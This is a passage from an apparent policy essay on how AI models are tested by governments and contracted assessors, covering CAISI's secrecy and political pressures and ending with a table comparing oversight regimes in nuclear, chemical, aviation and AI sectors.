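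The public has learned less as the government has gained access. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The testing framework is also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted in September that neither the government nor a developer has to release the results or even say whether a model was reviewed. Altman's disclosure that OpenAI had submitted Astra was therefore voluntary. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them.

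Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But that risk doesn't justify hiding which models the government has tested or whether the developer fixed the problems it found. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the public more information than the government's testing does, even though METR is a private body working under a contract.

CAISI has no clients, but it is not independent of politics. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, after White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned a few months later. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation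 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Staff at CAISI, the US center for AI safety, are reporting to the White House, according to the Associated Press, though the arrangement was informal in November. Critics told the AP that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's and around a twentieth of what Anthropic alone expects to spend each year on its programme with Accenture.

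The Associated Press contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The agency buys the cars from dealers, so it does not need manufacturers' cooperation. An AI institute could test released models in much the same way. But it could not examine unreleased models or the agents that developers use internally, and those are the cases in which outsiders most need help.

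A legal power to demand access, which the European Commission already has, would change more than a bigger budget would. But the FAA had strong powers over Boeing and used them poorly, so such a power works only if the body that holds it can publish its findings and protect its experts from their own managers.

### The five questions side by side

The table describes Responsible Care as King and Lenox studied it and aviation as it was when the FAA certified the MAX. The other rows describe current arrangements, except for the Illinois audits, which begin in 2028.

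| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who chooses the assessor? | Who can compel access? | Who sees the report? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: INPO | Operators, through dues | INPO | The NRC, by law | The operator; chief executives see the ranking | Peer pressure and higher premiums; the NRC can close the plant |
| Chemicals: Responsible Care | Each company | No one; companies assess themselves | No one | The trade association | Gentle pressure; expulsion, in theory |
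| Aviation: delegated certification | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The FAA | The FAA, if the manufacturer's staff pass on what they know | The FAA can refuse a certificate or ground the aircraft |
| AI: embedded assessments | Donors for METR; Anthropic for Accenture | The developer | No one, beyond the contract | The developer; usually the public, with redactions | The developer decides; readers may object |
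| AI: Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | The state, by law | The developer; the public gets a summary and a redacted copy | Bad publicity; penalties of up to $3 million per violation |
| AI: Britain's AISI | Taxpayers | The government, if the developer agrees | No one | The developer and the government; the public sees some results | The developer decides |
| AI: America's CAISSI | Taxpayers | The government, if the developer agrees | No one | The developer and the government | The developer decides |
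| AI: European Commission | Taxpayers | The Commission | The Commission, by law | The Commission | Fines; an order to recall the model |
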